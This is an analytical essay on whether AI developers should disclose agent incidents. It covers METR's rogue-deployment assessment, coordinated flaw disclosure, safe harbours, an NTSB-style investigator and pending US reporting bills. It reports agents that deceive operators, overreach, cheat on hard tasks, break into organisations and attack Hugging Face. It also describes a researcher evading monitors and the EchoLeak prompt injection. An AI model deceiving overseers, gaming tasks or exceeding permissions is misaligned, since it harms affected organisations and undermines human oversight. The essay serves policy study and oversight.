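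Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. According to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Google told METR that AI assisted "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI said that AI had become part of daily research. Anthropic also shared findings from the three-week exercise against its monitors, which one of its employees had set up separately. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

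METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence around means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation.

To assess whether agents had the means to carry out a rogue deployment, METR combined the companies' accounts with benchmarks and open-ended tasks of its own. It found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, all of which a rogue deployment would need if people were looking for it.

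On motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents overreached, deceived their operators, or both. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and on what it did to conceal this. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest test tasks involved cheating. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain lasting power.

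Some of the 44 incidents came from system cards and other public reports, some from METR's own tests, and some from companies that reported them to METR privately. The private reports matter most to the case for confidentiality, because they let an outside analysis include events the public might otherwise never have heard of. The total is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is, since it depends on what companies noticed and chose to pass on.

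Opportunity depended on the safeguards. The agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR knew of no company with strict requirements for human oversight of their actions. Monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. At Anthropic, the METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private, whereas monitors can read a model's reasoning. If they had been able to read the researcher's notes in the same way, they would have caught the attempt almost at once. METR inferred that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

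METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

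#### The terms of the pilot

METR set out the conditions on which it had obtained all this:

- No company had the right to approve the public report. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval.
- Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement.
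- Each company could leave silently, for any reason, at any point before it approved the inclusion of any of its non-public information.
- METR sent the companies a non-final draft one week before the planned publication date, as a courtesy and not for approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to improve accuracy or add information.

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company had removed information important to the conclusions. METR admitted that companies had also removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. Similarly, readers can see that four companies stayed to the end, but because companies had the right to leave silently, readers would not have learned of a fifth that left.

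METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced its choices. This was partly why it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. METR sometimes held back unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. It still stands by its conclusions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public may see.

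All the influences METR described would make a report milder, so they give readers little reason to doubt the finding that small rogue deployments were possible. Readers have more reason to be wary of what the report omits about any one company. It would be little help to a customer who wanted to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

### Keeping the secrets safe

A developer that gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model has to trust the evaluator's security as well as its discretion. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public material to information confined to one team. Each unreleased model receives an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it refers to. Only the researchers evaluating a model can run it or read its output. New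 employees practise handling sensitive questions in mock conversations, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

The same rules limit what METR's staff can tell the public. They may comment on a developer using only public information, and may make sweeping comparisons between companies only in official communications. METR also places companies' internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, alongside training methods and release dates. An evaluator that learned of a break-in under such an agreement might therefore need the developer's consent to warn the affected organisation.

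METR (2026) disclosed in August that outsiders had twice targeted its systems that year. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the server's software, which AI had largely written, silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker got one of the agents to reveal a key to publicly available models and used it to spend about $600,000 in credits over three weeks.

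METR was slow to notice because it was accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and because the developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill or spending limit alerted it. It has since added spending alerts where it can, and it now requires a security review before researchers put applications online.

The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no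 sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

METR believes that the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, although they could have reached some in the second. This account rests on METR's own investigation with its security consultants. After the incidents, METR separated its public applications from its internal systems and hired a head of security. It showed the post to several AI companies before publication and changed some minor wording at their suggestion. The incidents give developers a legitimate reason to be careful about what they hand over. They also make it harder to extend the deepest access to small evaluators, which may not be able to pay for comparable protection.

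### Conclusions without the evidence

Giving evaluators deeper access can leave readers with less to check. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, for an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

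The redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) differs sharply from the one in the Frontier Risk Report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

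In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive. He said they could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. That work was separate from the employee-level access that Anthropic granted METR in October, which CNA describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

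His argument is plausible for this subject, because a precise account of what speeds up AI research could help a competitor. It applies less well to the bare facts of an incident, but an agreement written to protect training methods can also cover those facts, unless the evaluator has negotiated the right to publish them.

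## The case for publication without the developer's approval

No company could veto METR's Frontier Risk Report, but each could remove its own information from the text or withdraw without the public knowing. Supporters of independent publication object to this control. They think the public, and not only the developer and its chosen evaluator, should learn of serious behaviour. They also think whoever investigates should write the text and decide when to release it, while the developer may point out errors and publish a reply.

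People can protect themselves from a behaviour only if they know about it. A business that learns that agents sometimes submit live forms during an exercise can remove its own agents' permission to submit them. Other developers also learn where to look. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that once OpenAI's summer incident became known, developers quickly found similar incidents, previously undiscovered or undisclosed, at other firms. They were probably referring to Anthropic's July review, among others.

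Publication also lets other researchers check the work, and investigations of AI agents need checking. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* that the investigators from METR and Redwood had so many logs and messages to read that they relied on AI models to assess them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood said that the models' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A second team could find such errors only if it had the logs as well as the conclusions.

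The last reason is that an investigator who needs the company's consent to publish may soften an awkward finding to save the rest of the report or to keep access to the next model. If the investigator has the right to publish from the start, the company has much less bargaining power.

There are two practical ways to publish without the developer's permission. Researchers can test publicly available models, or an independent body with legal powers can investigate an accident and issue its own report.

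### Testing public models

Anyone with an account can test a released chatbot or agent. If a developer publishes the trained model itself, known as an open-weight model, researchers can also download it and run it on their own computers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) thought that most independent red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) concentrated on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 2. Researchers testing Llama 2 did not risk losing an account. Matias and Zhang cite an example of such work from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread.

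Outside tests are good at finding weaknesses and tendencies, but they cannot establish what an unreleased model did in its developer's own sandbox. Longpre and colleagues point out that even with a released model, a tester often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

Researchers who find something serious must decide whom to tell first. Computer security has a settled procedure for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) traces back about 30 years. The researcher first reports the fault privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor then has a set period to develop and distribute a fix. After that, the researcher publishes the fault, often with an entry in a shared catalogue, so that users can check whether they have the faulty product.

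Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix each one it reports. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). A vendor therefore cannot keep a fault secret indefinitely by ignoring the report, although it can decide whether users have a fix before the team publishes.

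AI developers use the same procedure when they find faults in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 90-day deadline for faults reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the deadline is 30 days for critical and high-severity faults and 45 days for the rest. A vendor that is making progress may get another 14 days. If attackers are already exploiting the fault, Anthropic aims for a seven-day deadline. If a vendor doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to involve an outside coordinator and then publish at the deadline.

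Anthropic's rules for people who find faults in its own systems favour the company more. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a vulnerability exists until it has confirmed the finding in writing. The policy sets no deadline for this confirmation, though it refers researchers to the general guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. The policy also covers only infrastructure and code. Researchers who find unwanted model behaviour can report it by email.

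### Why a learned behaviour is harder to fix

An engineer can usually fix an ordinary software bug by finding the faulty lines, changing them and confirming that the input which caused the failure no longer does so. A model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together. Changing those numbers to remove one behaviour can affect others. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, altering its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies. All of these take longer than a typical software patch, and retraining may only hide the behaviour without removing it.

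It is also harder to agree that a fault exists. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, which users expect to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is of little use, and even thousands may not show that anything is wrong, but a repeatable method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Other behaviours are unacceptable even once. Reports about agents fall all along this range, so OpenAI (2026) had to set a threshold for its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports. A hidden instruction that hijacks an agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time.

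Most developers also run their models on their own servers and can change them without telling users. A researcher may be unable to reproduce the behaviour, and cannot easily tell whether the developer fixed it or the model just behaved differently that day. Models from several developers may share a weakness, so *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends disclosure centres to which companies and agencies could subscribe. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

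These differences often make a 90-day deadline for a complete fix unrealistic. They are a weaker argument against having a deadline at all, because a developer can restrict an agent's permissions, add a filter or warn its customers long before it has retrained the model.

Cattell and colleagues adapt the procedure and call it coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, so it needn't involve an attacker or a security hole. Developers would document intent and scope in advance, in an extended version of the model card, a standard description of a model. The scope would grow to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen, because a developer could otherwise escape criticism by defining it narrowly. An automated process would help reproduce reports, and an independent panel would decide disputed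 cases.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test a public model without an agreement can still lose their accounts or be sued. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven AI companies in 2024 and found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of the research that uncovers safety flaws. They knew of suspended accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning after the artist showed that its image generator reproduced copyrighted material. American researchers also risked claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

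Their evidence that this deters research is weaker. They drew it from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who had already given up or never started.

They asked developers for two voluntary commitments:

- A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who follow the company's disclosure rules. These would include respecting users' privacy and keeping a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
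- A technical safe harbour protects the same researchers from losing their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Longpre and colleagues argue that the protection would not shelter criminals, because anyone claiming it would have to show afterwards that they followed the rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

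Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft. In February 2025, however, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard text for companies to adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to partly relax restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers pursued by third parties. The announcement named Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but did not list the companies that had adopted the text. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne had earlier pressed the US Justice Department to explain how the department's policy on good-faith security research applied to AI.

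OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 widened what researchers can report to include harmful actions by an agent, even when no security vulnerability is involved. The reporter must show plausible and material harm. The programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, though OpenAI and Anthropic both run separate programmes for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests. OpenAI doubled the reward in its private biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000. But Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 still reserved to the company the "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues had criticised almost the same wording two years earlier.

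A reward can bring a report to the company without making it public. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, and three allowed the reporter to remain anonymous. They found little evidence that developers published the reports they received or passed them to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Researchers using their tool answer at least six questions to produce one report, which they can keep or send to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

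### The accident investigator

Supporters of independent publication use aviation, especially the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as a model for incidents inside a company. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), NTSB investigators can visit accident sites, see all flight logs and maintenance records, and interview the relevant staff. The NTSB can also subpoena evidence.

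Under the NTSB's party system, manufacturers and airlines take part in an accident investigation but do not control it. They supply engineers, who know the aircraft best, to help establish the facts. They may submit their own proposed findings, but they may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and the NTSB analyses the evidence and determines the probable cause without them. They also need the NTSB's approval before they release information from the investigation. In the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the investigator, METR, needed the developer's approval to release information.

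The NTSB is also separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, so it can criticise the regulator. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The NTSB blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly close to the airport without safeguards and for failing to act on warnings, according to Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*. It then publicly graded the FAA's responses and rated 11 of 33 unacceptable, according to Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this separation of operators, regulators and investigators as essential because, without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

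Accident investigators aim to learn lessons, not assign blame. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) explains that European rules bar anyone from using information from major air-accident investigations to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. *Beyond Training* summarises a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis that calls for the same separation from liability in the incident rules of the EU's AI Act, and for independent investigation authorities.

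The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. Since 2008 it has called for aircraft to carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them (WTOP, *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'*, 2026). It believes this equipment would have prevented the Washington collision, yet Congress was still arguing in 2026 over whether to require it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving an AI agency more power. The agency could demand all the information it needed to find an incident's root cause, and companies would have to make the changes it recommended.

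The air-accident model would need other changes too. The NTSB took about a year to determine the cause of the Washington collision, and a developer may have replaced its AI system by then. *Robot Accident Investigation* points out that airlines and hospitals conduct most routine investigations themselves, in days or weeks, which suggests reserving the national body for the most serious cases. An air crash is also impossible to hide, whereas an agent's break-in may be known only to the company that ran the agent, so someone would have to notify an AI investigator before it could use any of its powers.

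After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI limited the scope of METR and Redwood's investigation. Kahn reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer did this after a crash. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel AI companies to hand over evidence.

### Dangerous detail, missing context and closed doors

Publication can help attackers; someone with bad intentions could learn from the Toronto worm research, for example. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues add that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a target, so their tool does not keep the reports. Coordinated disclosure already addresses much of this risk by delaying publication. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a vendor releases a patch before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

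Partial publication is the other remedy. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week, that it has reported a fault. Willis (2025) explained that a company's fix often takes a long time to reach other companies' products that depend on its software, and users are not safe until they install it. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists each fault's vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical detail. One entry from 30 October 2026 shows only that Apple has until 28 January 2027 to deal with a fault in part of macOS. A similar notice about an AI incident could name the model, the kind of boundary it crossed and the date by which a fuller account would follow. This would be of little use to an attacker but would stop the developer from keeping the whole matter quiet.

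Reports can also mislead. Cattell and colleagues warn that an outsider may produce a damning report about a system that is working as well as anyone could expect, and that a vendor may dismiss a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't verify. They propose their independent panel partly for these reasons. Matias and Zhang think published accounts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting incidents and analysing them.

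Readers can misunderstand an approved report as easily as any other, so giving the developer control over the text would not solve this problem. After METR and Redwood published their findings on the Hugging Face attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' activity on their improvised message board as the work of several AI "civilizations". Critics replied that such language drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn agreed with them about responsibility but thought the metaphor helped non-experts understand the danger. This debate was possible because the findings were public. A developer that thinks a report lacks context does not need a veto, because it can supply the context in a published reply.

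The hardest objection to answer is that a company that cannot control what evaluators publish may stop inviting them. It may also record or report less, a question that needs evidence from other fields. Supporters can point to the four large developers that took part in the Frontier Risk Report without a veto. Researchers who test public models need only an account or a downloaded copy, and a safe harbour would make the account harder to take away. The NTSB doesn't need an invitation, because its powers come from statute. But if an evaluator without such powers wants to study an unreleased model and insists on publishing whatever it finds, the developer may choose someone else.

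## The case for a legal duty to report to government

A legal duty would bind even a developer that turns away evaluators whose terms it dislikes. Advocates of compulsory reporting also argue that only a government could combine detailed evidence with a view across the whole industry. Ezell and colleagues point out that public databases lack the logs and that each developer has them only for its own systems. A regulator could demand them from every company. Hoefer expects a large collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures, and which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm.

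A government could also warn people at risk. If agents from two companies exploited the same flaw in server software, an agency could alert everyone who runs that software without revealing which companies reported it.

Compulsory reporting would also be fairer to companies, because those that disclose problems would be at less of a disadvantage if competitors that now stay silent had to report too. This may be one reason a developer would ask for such rules. OpenAI publicly lobbied Congress for mandatory national safety requirements in September 2026, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

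Existing US law covers only some events. CNA explained in September that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that Congress had not defined an AI incident, or decided how long an investigation should take and who should conduct it. California and a few other states require some reports, under narrow definitions.

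### The bills before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in June 2026. His press release, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, argues that the country has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced AI system. The bill would require developers to tell the Department of Commerce about:

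- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run it), a credible attempt at theft, or signs that the model is trying to copy them out by itself;
- capabilities that could materially help people carry out serious cyberattacks or build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
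- evidence that a model, without prompting, can materially speed up or automate the development of advanced AI, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety;
- near misses, in which one of these events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider's action prevented it.

Commerce could add other events by regulation.

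The clause on evading oversight doesn't require harm, so it would cover much of the behaviour that developers now choose whether and when to describe in system cards. It exempts behaviour that appears only because a test was designed to provoke it, if the model is not in production use and would not be expected to behave similarly there. The developer would be the first to judge whether the exemption applies. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests designed to elicit hacking, but not the hacking of real companies, so a lawyer could argue for or against exempting that behaviour.

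The near-miss clause has a bigger gap because it excludes events that the developer's own safeguards prevented. Some of those cases would still be reportable as attempts to evade oversight. The rest would not, and the government needs to hear about them to learn which safeguards work.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June with one sponsor and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

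Its main rival grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft but called it unlikely to pass. House Democrats had signalled strong opposition, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and the draft's most controversial clause would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years.

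The successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dates from July. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model;
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that subverts the developer's controls and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

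*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four require no harm. But the threshold for deception is high. An agent that lied about finishing a coding task would not meet it, though the same lie might count as deceiving an operator under the Moran bill. The FRONTIER Act's definitions do not cover "loss of control", so much would depend on how officials and courts interpreted the term.

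Other proposals are narrower or less advanced. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary programme at NIST with a national database of AI flaws. Brown reports in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* that a House subcommittee proposed an incident-reporting programme for the Defense Department in its draft of the annual defence bill. LaCasse reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill in September.

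### Who reports, to whom and how soon

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) argues that policymakers should tie the reporting of cyber incidents to the public purposes it serves. The same approach helps with AI. An agency needs a few facts quickly to warn victims, but it needs detailed logs to find causes and can wait longer for them.

The Moran bill would leave Commerce to decide which developers must report, giving it 180 days after enactment to set thresholds and designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks. The FRONTIER Act covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A fixed number is easier to apply, but it may miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power. The Moran bill does not oblige testing contractors or businesses that use a model to report, even if they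 were the first to see the incident. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report confidentially, so an employee or an affected organisation could alert the government if the developer had not.

Both bills would send the reports to the Department of Commerce, which contains NIST. The FRONTIER Act would send them to a new Under Secretary for AI Security there, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them too. Neither bill would send them to an independent investigator like the one that examines air accidents.

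The Moran bill gives developers seven days to report from when they know, or reasonably believe, that a reportable event has occurred, and requires faster reports if serious harm is imminent or continuing. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic publicly disclosed its July break-ins six days after identifying them, so it could have met the seven-day deadline without moving faster. A 72-hour deadline would have required Anthropic to report to government by the day it began notifying the affected organisations. OpenAI stayed silent about the Australian Medicare portal breach for a month, and would have missed either deadline if the law had covered that breach.

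A deadline of this kind does not help with an event that the developer has not noticed. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January but was not discovered until August. The Moran bill would not require a company to search its transcripts, and a company that searched less would find fewer events to report.

Under the Moran bill, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs after receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. This is the 48-hour deadline mentioned in press accounts, and it does not apply to developers. Moran's press release uses the example of a report with evidence that a model can improve itself, but the bill sets no special deadline for self-improvement unless it poses that kind of risk.

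### What investigators need from a report

Even developers often find it hard to identify the cause of an AI incident. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that the new version flattered users excessively. The company suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial but were harmful when combined. Ezell and colleagues use this case to argue that investigators need a systematic way to generate and test explanations. They borrow the approach from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the pilot's error back to supervision and company policy.

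Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent: its training data, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools available and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out. They stress that the term "cognitive errors" describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

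In the visa case, for example, the contextual factors include the practice form that closed or failed to load and the live form that the agent could reach. The cognitive error could have been failing to recognise that the second form was real, or deciding to submit it anyway. Better labelling of practice forms might prevent the first error, but the second would require changes to the model's training or permissions. To tell which occurred, an investigator would need the agent's chain of thought and a record of what it saw on each page.

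Ezell and colleagues propose that every report should identify the exact model and version, its settings, the tools it used and what those tools allowed it to do, and should include activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer should also keep complete time-stamped logs of every component, records of how it trained and changed the system, and details of each exchange with a tool, and should hand these over if an investigator asks. In serious cases, the developer should also provide secure access to the same version of the model so that the investigator can rerun the event.

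EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shows what outsiders cannot learn without this evidence. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. The public notices described the attack, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and followed them anyway. They also could not judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

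Companies also need to keep the logs until someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed with some customers to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation requires it, and setting a longer period from the start when an agent handles money or other sensitive tasks.

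Neither bill requires this much in a report. The Moran bill calls for a description of the event, the date it was discovered, any known cause or failed safeguard, and the implications for security. It does not mention transcripts or the chain of thought, though Commerce could add them. It would also let Commerce demand records and summon witnesses, but only to check whether a company had complied with the reporting law. This is much weaker than a power to investigate why the agent acted as it did. The FRONTIER Act specifies only the date, the reason the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model, though officials could require more by regulation.

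### Who may read the reports, and what they may do with them

The public would see almost nothing under the Moran bill, which exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests at every level of government and doesn't provide for a public summary. Commerce could share the reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies and use them to prevent harm, which would allow it to warn an organisation that an agent had entered its systems. But neither Commerce nor the developer would have to give that warning. Whether reporting protects people at risk would therefore depend on officials' judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the president would receive a yearly report from 2028 with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

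To encourage candour, the Moran bill would protect a company that reports. Nobody could use the report against the company in a lawsuit, prosecution or regulatory proceeding, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or take action against it. The exceptions are for preventing danger and enforcing the reporting duty. The company would still be liable for the underlying event if someone proved the case with independently obtained evidence. The protection in legal proceedings covers only the report and material created solely to prepare it, so a plaintiff could still seek the original logs. The bill would not protect an employee who reports something the company has concealed.

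A company that failed to report could owe up to $2 million a day under the Moran bill, or up to $1 million a day under the FRONTIER Act. A 30-day delay could cost it up to $60 million or $30 million, respectively. Fines of this size would matter to any company that expected officials to discover the failure.

### The White House's demand

While these bills were pending, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure in October and called reporting a national security duty, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The Force also warned that it would not tolerate late notice, inadequate repairs or attempts to avoid responsibility, according to the Turkish broadcaster's report *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super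 Intelligence Force"* names its other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

The demand leaves most details of a reporting system unspecified. "Immediately" could mean as soon as an agent acts, as soon as a monitor raises an alert, or as soon as engineers understand what happened. Hoefer describes the Force's interest as broad, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, whereas the voluntary practices of NIST, NSA and CISA mainly concern agents that exceed their limits without being instructed to.

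The demand's legal status is also doubtful. In an interview on 17 October, about a week after the Force had called reporting compulsory, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why it was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Without a federal law that clearly requires such reports, the demand rests on political pressure. That pressure may be considerable, but a company's lawyers have no written rule that sets out what would satisfy it.

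In early November, Hoefer described Michael's assignment to design a reporting procedure, but there was no sign of a published version. The Force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If the count began on the day Trump announced the Force, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Kupor has suggested that officials will want more than companies' own accounts. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed outside auditors who would report to company boards and whose findings the government could check.

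### Floods, leaks, lawsuits and expertise

The Frontier Model Forum fears that broad reporting duties would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones, and the Moran bill gives some basis for that fear. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived their operators or overreached. If Commerce read the bill's clause on deception literally, a large developer might have something to report every day. The clauses on dangerous capabilities could also require a report for most new frontier models. However, the bill directs Commerce to describe the reportable categories clearly and avoid undue burdens, so the department could set a minimum severity or accept minor events in batches. The FRONTIER Act's narrower definitions would reduce the number of reports but miss more of the early signs that make reporting useful. Under that act, officials would have to review every report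 from a developer but could choose which reports from the public to review.

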